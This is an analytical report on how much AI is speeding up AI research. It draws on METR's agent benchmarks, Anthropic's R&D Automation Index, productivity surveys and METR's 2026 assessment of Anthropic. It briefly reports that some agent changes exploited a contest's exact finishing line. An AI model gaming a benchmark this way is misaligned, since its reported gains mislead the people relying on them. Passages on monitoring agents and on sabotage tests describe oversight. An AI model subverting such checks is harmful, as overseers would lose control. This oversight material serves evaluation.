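| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The human cost could easily be above $2,500, because the estimate leaves out what contributors spent on chips and most of their time reading and discussing ideas. The dollar figures are therefore rough, but the finding that $10,000 of AI work produced a gain of at most about 1.5% is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the human estimate.

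Running the same agent again would not necessarily produce another 1.5%. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement soon picks all the fruit it can reach, and a second run finds little more. The horizon can therefore overstate the agent's value. If an agent gains 1% for $500 and then gets stuck, its horizon is $2,500, but it has saved only $2,000.

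The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the two best models' ideas were good enough to include, but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". One exception was GPT-5.5's faster way to load data, which he considered the "coolest one". Some other changes exploited the contest's exact finishing line and would be useless elsewhere. Without those, Opus 4.8's gain shrinks by about 40% and GPT-5.5's by half.

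These results may understate what AI could do by late 2026. The record METR started from already included some improvements found by AI, which left fewer for its agents to find, and the agents probably wasted money on unnecessary experiments. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The test also did not measure people working with AI, which is how most researchers use it.

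If an agent remained cheaper than people at every budget, the curves would never cross and the horizon would be undefined. METR notes that if this were true of all frontier AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research, including the milestone Cotra calls parity.

### Research questions without a score

In the speedrun, timing shows whether an idea worked. Many research projects have no such measure, so the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on this kind of research, using two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to chips. The researchers who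 wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed faulty chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

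The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches. They dropped the most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and never started over. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Throughout the project, AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the authors later criticised, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, but it spent its whole budget in about two days.

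The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The study is good evidence that Opus 4.8 could not reliably complete this kind of project alone, but it provides little evidence about how much the same model would help a researcher who supplied the judgement.

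Claude did much better on an open-ended problem whose results could be scored. Anthropic tested how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. It scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between a poor result and the best possible one. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time and cost about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

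AI's weakness at unscored research matters more for takeoff if AI progress depends heavily on such research. Anthropic argues that most progress consists of many small improvements, which are often easy to measure. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research.

### From faster tasks to faster progress

A faster task does not make the whole project equally faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up half the work tenfold. That half now takes five days, the rest still takes 50, and the project finishes in 55 days, or 1.8 times as fast. In general,

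overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that AI affects and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20.0 |

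If AI speeds up only half of the work, doing that half 100 times faster instead of ten times faster hardly reduces the total time. Anthropic reports this kind of bottleneck in human review, which has limited how quickly the company can use new code since Claude began writing most of it.

The formula assumes that the project stays the same. Researchers with AI may run several projects at once or try experiments they would otherwise have skipped, in which case the formula understates the gain. It can also overstate the gain if the extra work has little value or if researchers have to wait for the same chips.

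Faster projects do not produce equally faster progress either, because AI also improves through larger training runs. Tadepalli attributed about 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software. If a tenfold speed-up on half the tasks made software progress 1.8 times as fast and the rest continued as before, overall progress would be about 1.4 times as fast (0.54 + 0.46 × 1.8). The speed-up would be smaller still after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic appears to have a similarly wide gap between productivity and progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while its benchmark index was rising only 1.9 times as fast as before.

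A takeoff would require the overall speed-up to keep growing, and the table suggests this could happen if people's share of the work kept shrinking. Once AI does its share almost instantly, the overall speed-up depends only on the share left to people. Cutting that share from 50% to 25% doubles the speed of the project, and cutting it to 12.5% doubles it again. The work that AI does worst therefore increasingly limits the speed-up. If judgement of the kind that Opus 4.8 lacked takes up 10% of a project and AI cannot speed it up, no improvement in coding can make the project more than ten times as fast.

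### What a decisive experiment would look like

The existing experiments each measure part of this chain. A decisive experiment would compare whole research projects at an AI company under different levels of AI help. Few researchers would now agree to work without AI, so the comparison group could use an older model, as in METR's pilot.

The company would first write down research questions that its staff consider worth a few months' work. It would then randomly assign each project the old or the new model and give every project the same number of chips. Reviewers who didn't know which model a team had used would judge the results, and the company would test any claimed improvement on a larger model. It would also have to count abandoned projects, because otherwise a model that produced many quick failures could look better than it was.

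Such a trial would be large but affordable. Suppose the time to reach a useful result typically differs by a factor of two from one project to another. An 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold speed-up would then require about 70 projects in each group. If each project took one researcher three months, the trial would take 35 researcher-years. That would cost roughly $10 million at the $300,000 salary METR assumed for a junior AI researcher, plus the cost of chips. A company racing its rivals might object more to the delay than to the expense, because half the projects would have to use an outdated model.

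A single trial would measure only how much AI helps at one time. To find out whether the effect is growing, the company would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models and compare each one with the same older model. If whole projects sped up more each time with the number of chips held fixed, that would be strong evidence that the self-improvement loop was getting stronger. If only individual tasks sped up more, the remaining human work or the shortage of chips would be holding the projects back. Giving some projects extra chips would help show which.

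## What AI companies report about automating their own research

Companies already keep records that could partly substitute for such a trial. These records cover real research instead of test tasks, and keeping them doesn't slow anyone down. But companies choose what to publish, and most published figures measure how much work AI does rather than how much faster research goes.

### What outsiders have asked companies to measure

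*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 metrics. Some track how far AI has taken over research, and others track whether people can still supervise it.

| Category | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score |
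| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Operations | Researchers' use of their time; defects in AI's work at each level of review; incidents in which AI tried to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number and performance of researchers; division of computing power among activities; computing's share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval |

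Software could measure how researchers use their time by classifying what is on their screens. Chan and colleagues would count it as strong evidence of automation if researchers moved from writing code and designing experiments to directing AI and reviewing its output. The software would miss any thinking done away from the computer, and staff might object to the surveillance.

Computing's share of research spending is easier to calculate, because companies already track spending on both computing and staff for their accounts. The share should rise as AI takes over work from staff, but it can also rise for other reasons. A company that spends $100 million on researchers and $300 million on computing has a computing share of 75%. If it doubles its computing budget to pay for a larger training run, the share rises to 86% with no change in automation.

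If a company's own use of AI, measured in computing power, grows faster than its customers' use, the increase is more likely to come from automation than from growth of the business. OpenAI has reported this kind of figure for its research computing, where the share devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

Chan and colleagues warn that automation and acceleration may not rise together, because one remaining human task, such as choosing research directions, can limit the pace of all the research. By Amdahl's law, cutting people's share of the work from 10% to 5% could double the speed of research but would raise the automated share by only five percentage points. Many of the metrics also measure automation that has already happened, so they would give little warning.

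Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) set out a similar list in *When AI Builds AI*, after a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. They divide indicators into broad AI capabilities, benchmarks of AI research skills, and signs from inside companies. They judged three indicators both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of progress in AI research, and researchers' own impressions. They thought the size and sophistication of the tasks that companies delegate to AI would be just as valuable but harder to collect.

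Toner and colleagues order benchmarks by the kind of research work they test, from engineering at the lowest level, through running experiments and then having ideas, to strategy and leadership at the highest. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. AI may not make visible progress on those until shortly before it automates research completely, so they suggest watching how quickly it moves up through the lower ones. They also doubt that more data would settle whether progress will accelerate or plateau, because workshop participants on each side had different ideas of how AI research works and could fit the same results into either.

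Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, and she would also like to know how much decision-making authority they give to AI. An independent body could collect the answers and publish industry totals, but she thinks people could guess each company's answers because there are so few leading companies. According to Mogensen and Stockton, she prefers publication to confidential reports to a government agency because a small agency without enough technical staff would struggle to interpret the data or raise a credible alarm. Some workshop participants said that companies already share information informally with governments, and that a strict legal duty to do so could make their lawyers more cautious.

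Toner and colleagues say voluntary disclosure is patchy because companies have little incentive to collect the data, want to keep useful details from competitors, and may prefer figures that attract investors. Outside inspection doesn't fully solve the problem. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

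### How much of the code AI writes

Companies most readily quote the share of their code that AI writes. Google's parent, Alphabet, said on an earnings call in early 2026 that AI wrote 50% of its new code, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Such a share is a poor measure of speed. If engineers write as much code by hand as before and AI adds seven times as much, total output is eight times higher and AI's share is 87.5%. The share is also 87.5% if total output stays the same and engineers write an eighth of what they used to. The share also can't exceed 100%, so it will soon stop showing any progress at Anthropic, however much Claude improves.

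Records of how well the work goes are more useful. Anthropic tracks how often Claude completes a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another Claude model judges whether a session succeeded, and Anthropic acknowledges that changes in the mix of work can affect the rate in the short term.

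Anthropic also looked for progress in research judgement, the skill at the top of the workshop's ladder. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed several models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A Claude model that could see how the session ended compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview had it 64% of the time in April 2026. The sample includes only moments when the researcher chose badly, so neither figure shows that Claude has better judgement than a researcher. The improvement between models is more meaningful because they were all tested on the same moments.

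### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing the R&D Automation Index, a broader measure of how much of its research Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced the index, also includes figures on the supervision of AI agents and the use of computing power.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, works out what to do about it, and tests and deploys the solution without any human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.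 None of the work was at AL5 and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own models produce the ratings. The models use internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. A Claude model might give Claude too much credit, or miss work that people did without writing about it. A constant bias would distort the level of the index more than its growth, but the bias may not be constant, because staff who talk to AI all day leave more written traces of its work than they did a year earlier. A simple check would be to have outsiders rate a random sample of the same tasks.

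The rise from under 1% to 26% amounts to a doubling about every five and a half weeks, which can't continue, because at that rate Claude would be leading more than 100% of the work by November. Like a benchmark score, the index has to flatten as it nears its maximum. The rise may also have been sudden because many tasks were just below the line between AL3 and AL4, so a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all across it. The index is good evidence that Anthropic now delegates much larger pieces of work than it did in February, but it can't show whether AI capability is growing exponentially or faster.

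The other figures relate to oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses most of their misbehavior. Chan and colleagues' sabotage tests, in which a company instructs an AI to misbehave and counts how often its systems catch it, would help distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July, and 12% of the computing for AI-driven research.

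### From eight times the code to twice the research

None of these figures says how much more research Anthropic's staff get done. In July 2026, Kwa tried to infer it from the company's report that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and discussing results:

U = M^β

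M is the factor by which code output has grown, β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the uplift, the factor by which each researcher's total output has grown. With M at 8 and β at 50%, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made researchers' other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.22.

This formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, assumes a fixed value for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa therefore repeated the calculation with other values.

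| Elasticity | Implied speed-up of coding | Time now spent on coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, because researchers produce eight times as much code in every case. If extra code is of little use without other work, they spend less time coding as it gets faster. They could then have reached the eightfold output only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a fourfold speed-up is enough. Kwa points out that this stability is partly luck, because the elasticity has almost no effect when output has grown by a factor of about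 7.4.

His assumption about the share of time researchers spent coding before AI matters more than the elasticity. He chose 50% because it was roughly the median answer among people he asked, and he didn't vary it. The first formula gives an uplift of 1.87 if the share was 30%, and 4.29 if it was 70%. For the uplift to be above 2, coding must have taken more than a third of their time.

The calculation also assumes that a line of code accomplishes as much as it used to. In METR's first trial, ten developers had some tasks where they could use AI and some where they couldn't. They wrote roughly 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use it, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, actual output has grown only 4.4-fold. Kwa combined this with a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code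 and got an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. He argues that wordiness can't explain most of the growth, because code per person has more than tripled since late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code and the figure was 2.5 times the old level.

Staff may also have AI agents write code that nobody needs, such as code that charts how a project's tasks depend on one another, because directing an agent is fun. The model doesn't account for this, since it assumes that people divide their time in whatever way is best for research. After allowing for these doubts, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. He adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

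Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Kwa's simplest formula converts these figures into uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8. The uplift rose by half and then by less than a fifth, so it grew over these three quarters, but its growth did not accelerate.

### What staff say about their own productivity

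Staff estimates of their own productivity are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the company's first announcement of the result, argues that a fourfold gain is very unlikely, but that a real one would be a reason to expect automated AI research much sooner.

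The trouble is partly that "productivity" has several meanings. Suppose a researcher used to fill a five-day week with experiments. With AI, she does six days' worth of experiments in four days, then spends the fifth day on a dashboard that would have taken 14 days by hand. All of this would take 20 days without AI, so she can truthfully report that AI makes her current work four times as fast. But if the dashboard is worthless, her useful output has grown by only 20%. Anthropic later explained that its question was about the kinds of project people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most such dashboards if respondents read the question carefully.

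Redwood Research prefers to ask how much faster all the staff would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, to make up for losing AI. It guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's staff would have had to work about 1.55 times as fast in April 2026. Hiring more people is a poor comparison, because four times as many people achieve much less than the same people working four times as fast.

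To convert this figure into AI progress, Redwood Research assumes that research speed grows with labour speed to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. It also assumes that better algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which AI labour doesn't speed up, account for the rest. The table applies these assumptions to the estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Speed of labour | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress |
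|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's poll | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Needed to double AI progress | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The exponents are rough guesses. Redwood Research also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those a fourfold gain would speed up AI progress by 1.3 to 2.1 times.

The last row matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The company said in April that it was well short of a sustained doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI, and that reaching one would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. If the observed uplift was fourfold, a doubling would require a 40-fold uplift. Under Redwood Research's formula, a 40-fold speed-up of labour would make AI progress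 more than five times as fast, so either the company uses a very different model or it doesn't take the poll's answer literally.

There are good reasons to doubt Anthropic's reported fourfold gain. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's figure to 2.7. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, in the company's February risk report, provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR's own 2026 survey of 349 technical staff found an average self-reported uplift of around 2, according to Kwa, but the respondents had a wider range of jobs than Anthropic's researchers and would not all have had such strong models.

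Overestimates can also grow. Anthropic's staff later reported a 12-fold gain, which by Redwood Research's formula would make AI progress nearly three times as fast. That is well above the 1.9 times in the company's own index.

### Success on real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published a more direct measure, the success rate of AI on its researchers' actual tasks, in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. The company also announced there that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

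Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so the claim doesn't mean that AI works alone for days. The intern label is defensible because human interns need help too, but a figure that includes assisted successes isn't comparable with METR's time horizons, for which the model works unaided.

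The data are monthly, from January to July. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, and in November OpenAI released an update with a longer series and a revised method. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these figures to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. By the same comparison, the original AI 2027 scenario's forecast was too high by a factor of more than 100.

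The 16-minute horizon already includes an allowance in AI's favour, because researchers sometimes set ambiguous or impossible tasks and the tools that AI uses sometimes fail. For example, if a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an AI that solved 80% of the others would succeed on only 72% overall. Using the task length at which the AI succeeds 72% of the time, instead of 80%, gives a longer horizon.

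Part of the remaining gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's figures are for skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field may be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes OpenAI's staff 16 minutes might therefore count as 160 minutes on METR's scale. That would leave gaps of about 3.3 and 4.1 times, or around two doublings. At a doubling every four months, AI performance on company tasks would be seven or eight months behind the benchmark. If the difference in human speed is smaller, more of the gap must come from messiness, which would fit METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks.

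Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, since a constant gap would delay every milestone by the same amount and leave the growth rate unchanged. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's first results as flat. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, exponential growth on benchmarks has not carried over to the work that matters most for takeoff.

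The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. At METR's recent rate, horizons should have doubled about once between June and October. On a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's, one doubling raises the success rate at a given task length only from 80% to about 86%. A small change in the tasks researchers delegate could hide that increase. As models improve, researchers probably give them harder tasks, including tasks that would take a person no longer than the old ones, so success rates could stay flat while ability rose. But researchers also learn which tasks AI handles badly and stop delegating them, which would push the rates up.

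OpenAI could largely remove both effects by saving a random sample of past tasks, with the code and data as they stood at the time, and giving the same sample to each new model. It would have to keep the solutions out of the training data and have people judge the many results that no program can score. If horizons on the fixed sample also grew slowly, Naam's case would be much stronger.

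## METR's 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Naam points out that Anthropic has not published records of real research tasks as detailed as OpenAI's. In 2026, however, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. METR wanted to learn whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop the speed-up soon. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

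### Access and redactions

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the time of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, quotes METR's list of the data it had access to: benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

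METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. Anthropic's cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but must rely on METR's judgement about its cause.

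Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

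METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Anthropic's preferred result isn't obvious, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

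### The ratio of two slopes

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which adds the company's own benchmarks and unreleased models. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) puts the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which, given METR's ratio, implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

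Dividing one slope by the other avoids some of the scale's problems. An error in the reference points, such as the one Todd described, would change both slopes by the same factor and leave the ratio the same. But if the scale were stretched only at the top, where the newest models are, the ratio would be too high. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores less certain.

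The ratio depends as much on the earlier slope as on the recent one. If Anthropic's models had improved by 20 points per year before October 2025 instead of 15, the same recent trend would give a ratio of only 1.45. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 across alternative analyses.

With models from all developers included, the ratio falls to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic may be too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its scores a better guide to real improvement. The all-developer figure is closer to what Epoch AI found in public data, where the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate since late 2024. Anthropic could have doubled its own pace without doubling that of the whole industry,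 because it was catching up with OpenAI's reasoning models.

METR says its overall estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the AECI focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, because factors other than AI may matter more than METR thinks, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, because automating more research could add to the speed-up, and because AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in AI's real-world effects.

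The focus on checkable tasks seems the most serious of these problems for forecasting AGI. Kinniment and colleagues found models weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding, so a doubled rate of progress on the AECI does not imply a doubled rate on every kind of research work.

### Mythos Preview and the unreleased models

The first sign of a break in Anthropic's trend came in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above it. Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored near the old trend. This could mean Anthropic had started training a larger and more capable class of model while its pace of improvement stayed the same. In that case, scores would jump once at Mythos Preview and then rise at the old rate.

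Mowshowitz thinks someone could reasonably have defended this reading based on public models alone, though he doubted it himself. The unreleased models make it harder to defend. METR had scores for three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because METR included the unreleased models.

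dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart to test the idea of a jump. A line with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope fitted well, and the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. If the slope instead changed ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to benefit from using it, the ratio was 1.69. A jump may therefore account for part of METR's 1.9, but these fits still leave a substantial increase in pace. They are an informal check on a small number of models with wide error bars.

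Some of the new models may also not be independent evidence about the trend. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that they are different versions of the same underlying models. They scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than those public models, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. The gap between Anthropic's internal and public models can be wider at other times, as it was when the company had finished Model 4 but not released it.

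Adding unreleased models can distort a trend if they are dated differently from released ones. Suppose a chart places older models at their release dates but new ones at the end of training, three months before release. A steady gain of 15 points in a year would then appear to take nine months, and the ratio of slopes would be 1.3 even though the pace hadn't changed. That mismatch is too small to explain a ratio of 1.9, but it would matter for the lower estimates.

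### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute each year, but steady percentage growth in compute should produce a straight line on an index of this kind. Compute would have to grow faster than before to bend the line upwards. Ho and colleagues found that ten times as much compute added about nine points to the ECI scores of Llama models. If the same holds for Anthropic's models, an extra 14 points a year would require the yearly growth factor to be about 36 times larger, for example 180-fold instead of fivefold. METR had Anthropic's training records and is very unlikely to have missed a change that large.

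That rules out compute as the cause of a lasting change in slope, but not of a jump. dprkay suspects that Anthropic used unusually little training compute for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make Mythos Preview look like a bigger advance than it was.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, then without AI it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast as before. The guess applies to the speed-up in October 2026, not to the whole year, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

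Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted. The published part concerns why the faster pace has lasted. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not have sustained it for this long. Since ideas get harder to find, a company needs ever more research effort just to keep up a faster pace. If compute growth has not sped up, the extra effort has to come from another input, and AI labour has grown the most.

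This argument is reasonable, but a series of breakthroughs or continued hiring could also sustain a faster pace. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring as one of the biggest factors, according to dprkay. Another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. The main reason to trust METR's guess is therefore that its staff saw the evidence, but they disagreed about how to interpret it.

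METR treated the staff's reported 12-fold productivity gain as very weak evidence. The figure came from informal Slack polls that staff had answered with little effort, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company equally. According to the interviews, researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, and it could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though they saw "signs of life".

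### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) estimates the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in her METR colleagues' assessment or see the unredacted report.

Like Redwood Research, Cotra accounts for the part of progress that comes from larger training runs. If only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times because METR's result is uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the required gain, or four to nine times. Months of faster progress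 have also already used up the easier ideas, so Cotra raises her estimate of the required labour speedup to about ten times.

She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain staff reported. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because her figure depends on rough assumptions and the staff's figure on informal polls. Kwa's estimate of a gain of about 2.5-fold for the second quarter of 2026 would make AI progress only 1.4 times as fast under Redwood Research's formula. If METR's attribution and Kwa's estimate are both right, either the gain grew a great deal by October or the formula gives labour too little weight.

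### Anthropic's factor of two

According to Cotra, Anthropic meets a threshold in the July 2026 version of its safety policy when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs. Rodriguez explains that by the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

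In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already objected that the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. Anthropic discussed such a speed-up in its August report, but the public and private versions gave different impressions.

The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

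METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

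Anthropic's position then changed within days, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes. The table lists the company's statements in order, along with the estimates from earlier system cards.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research is faster, but not by a factor of two |
| August | Private risk report | Central estimate just below two, possibly above |
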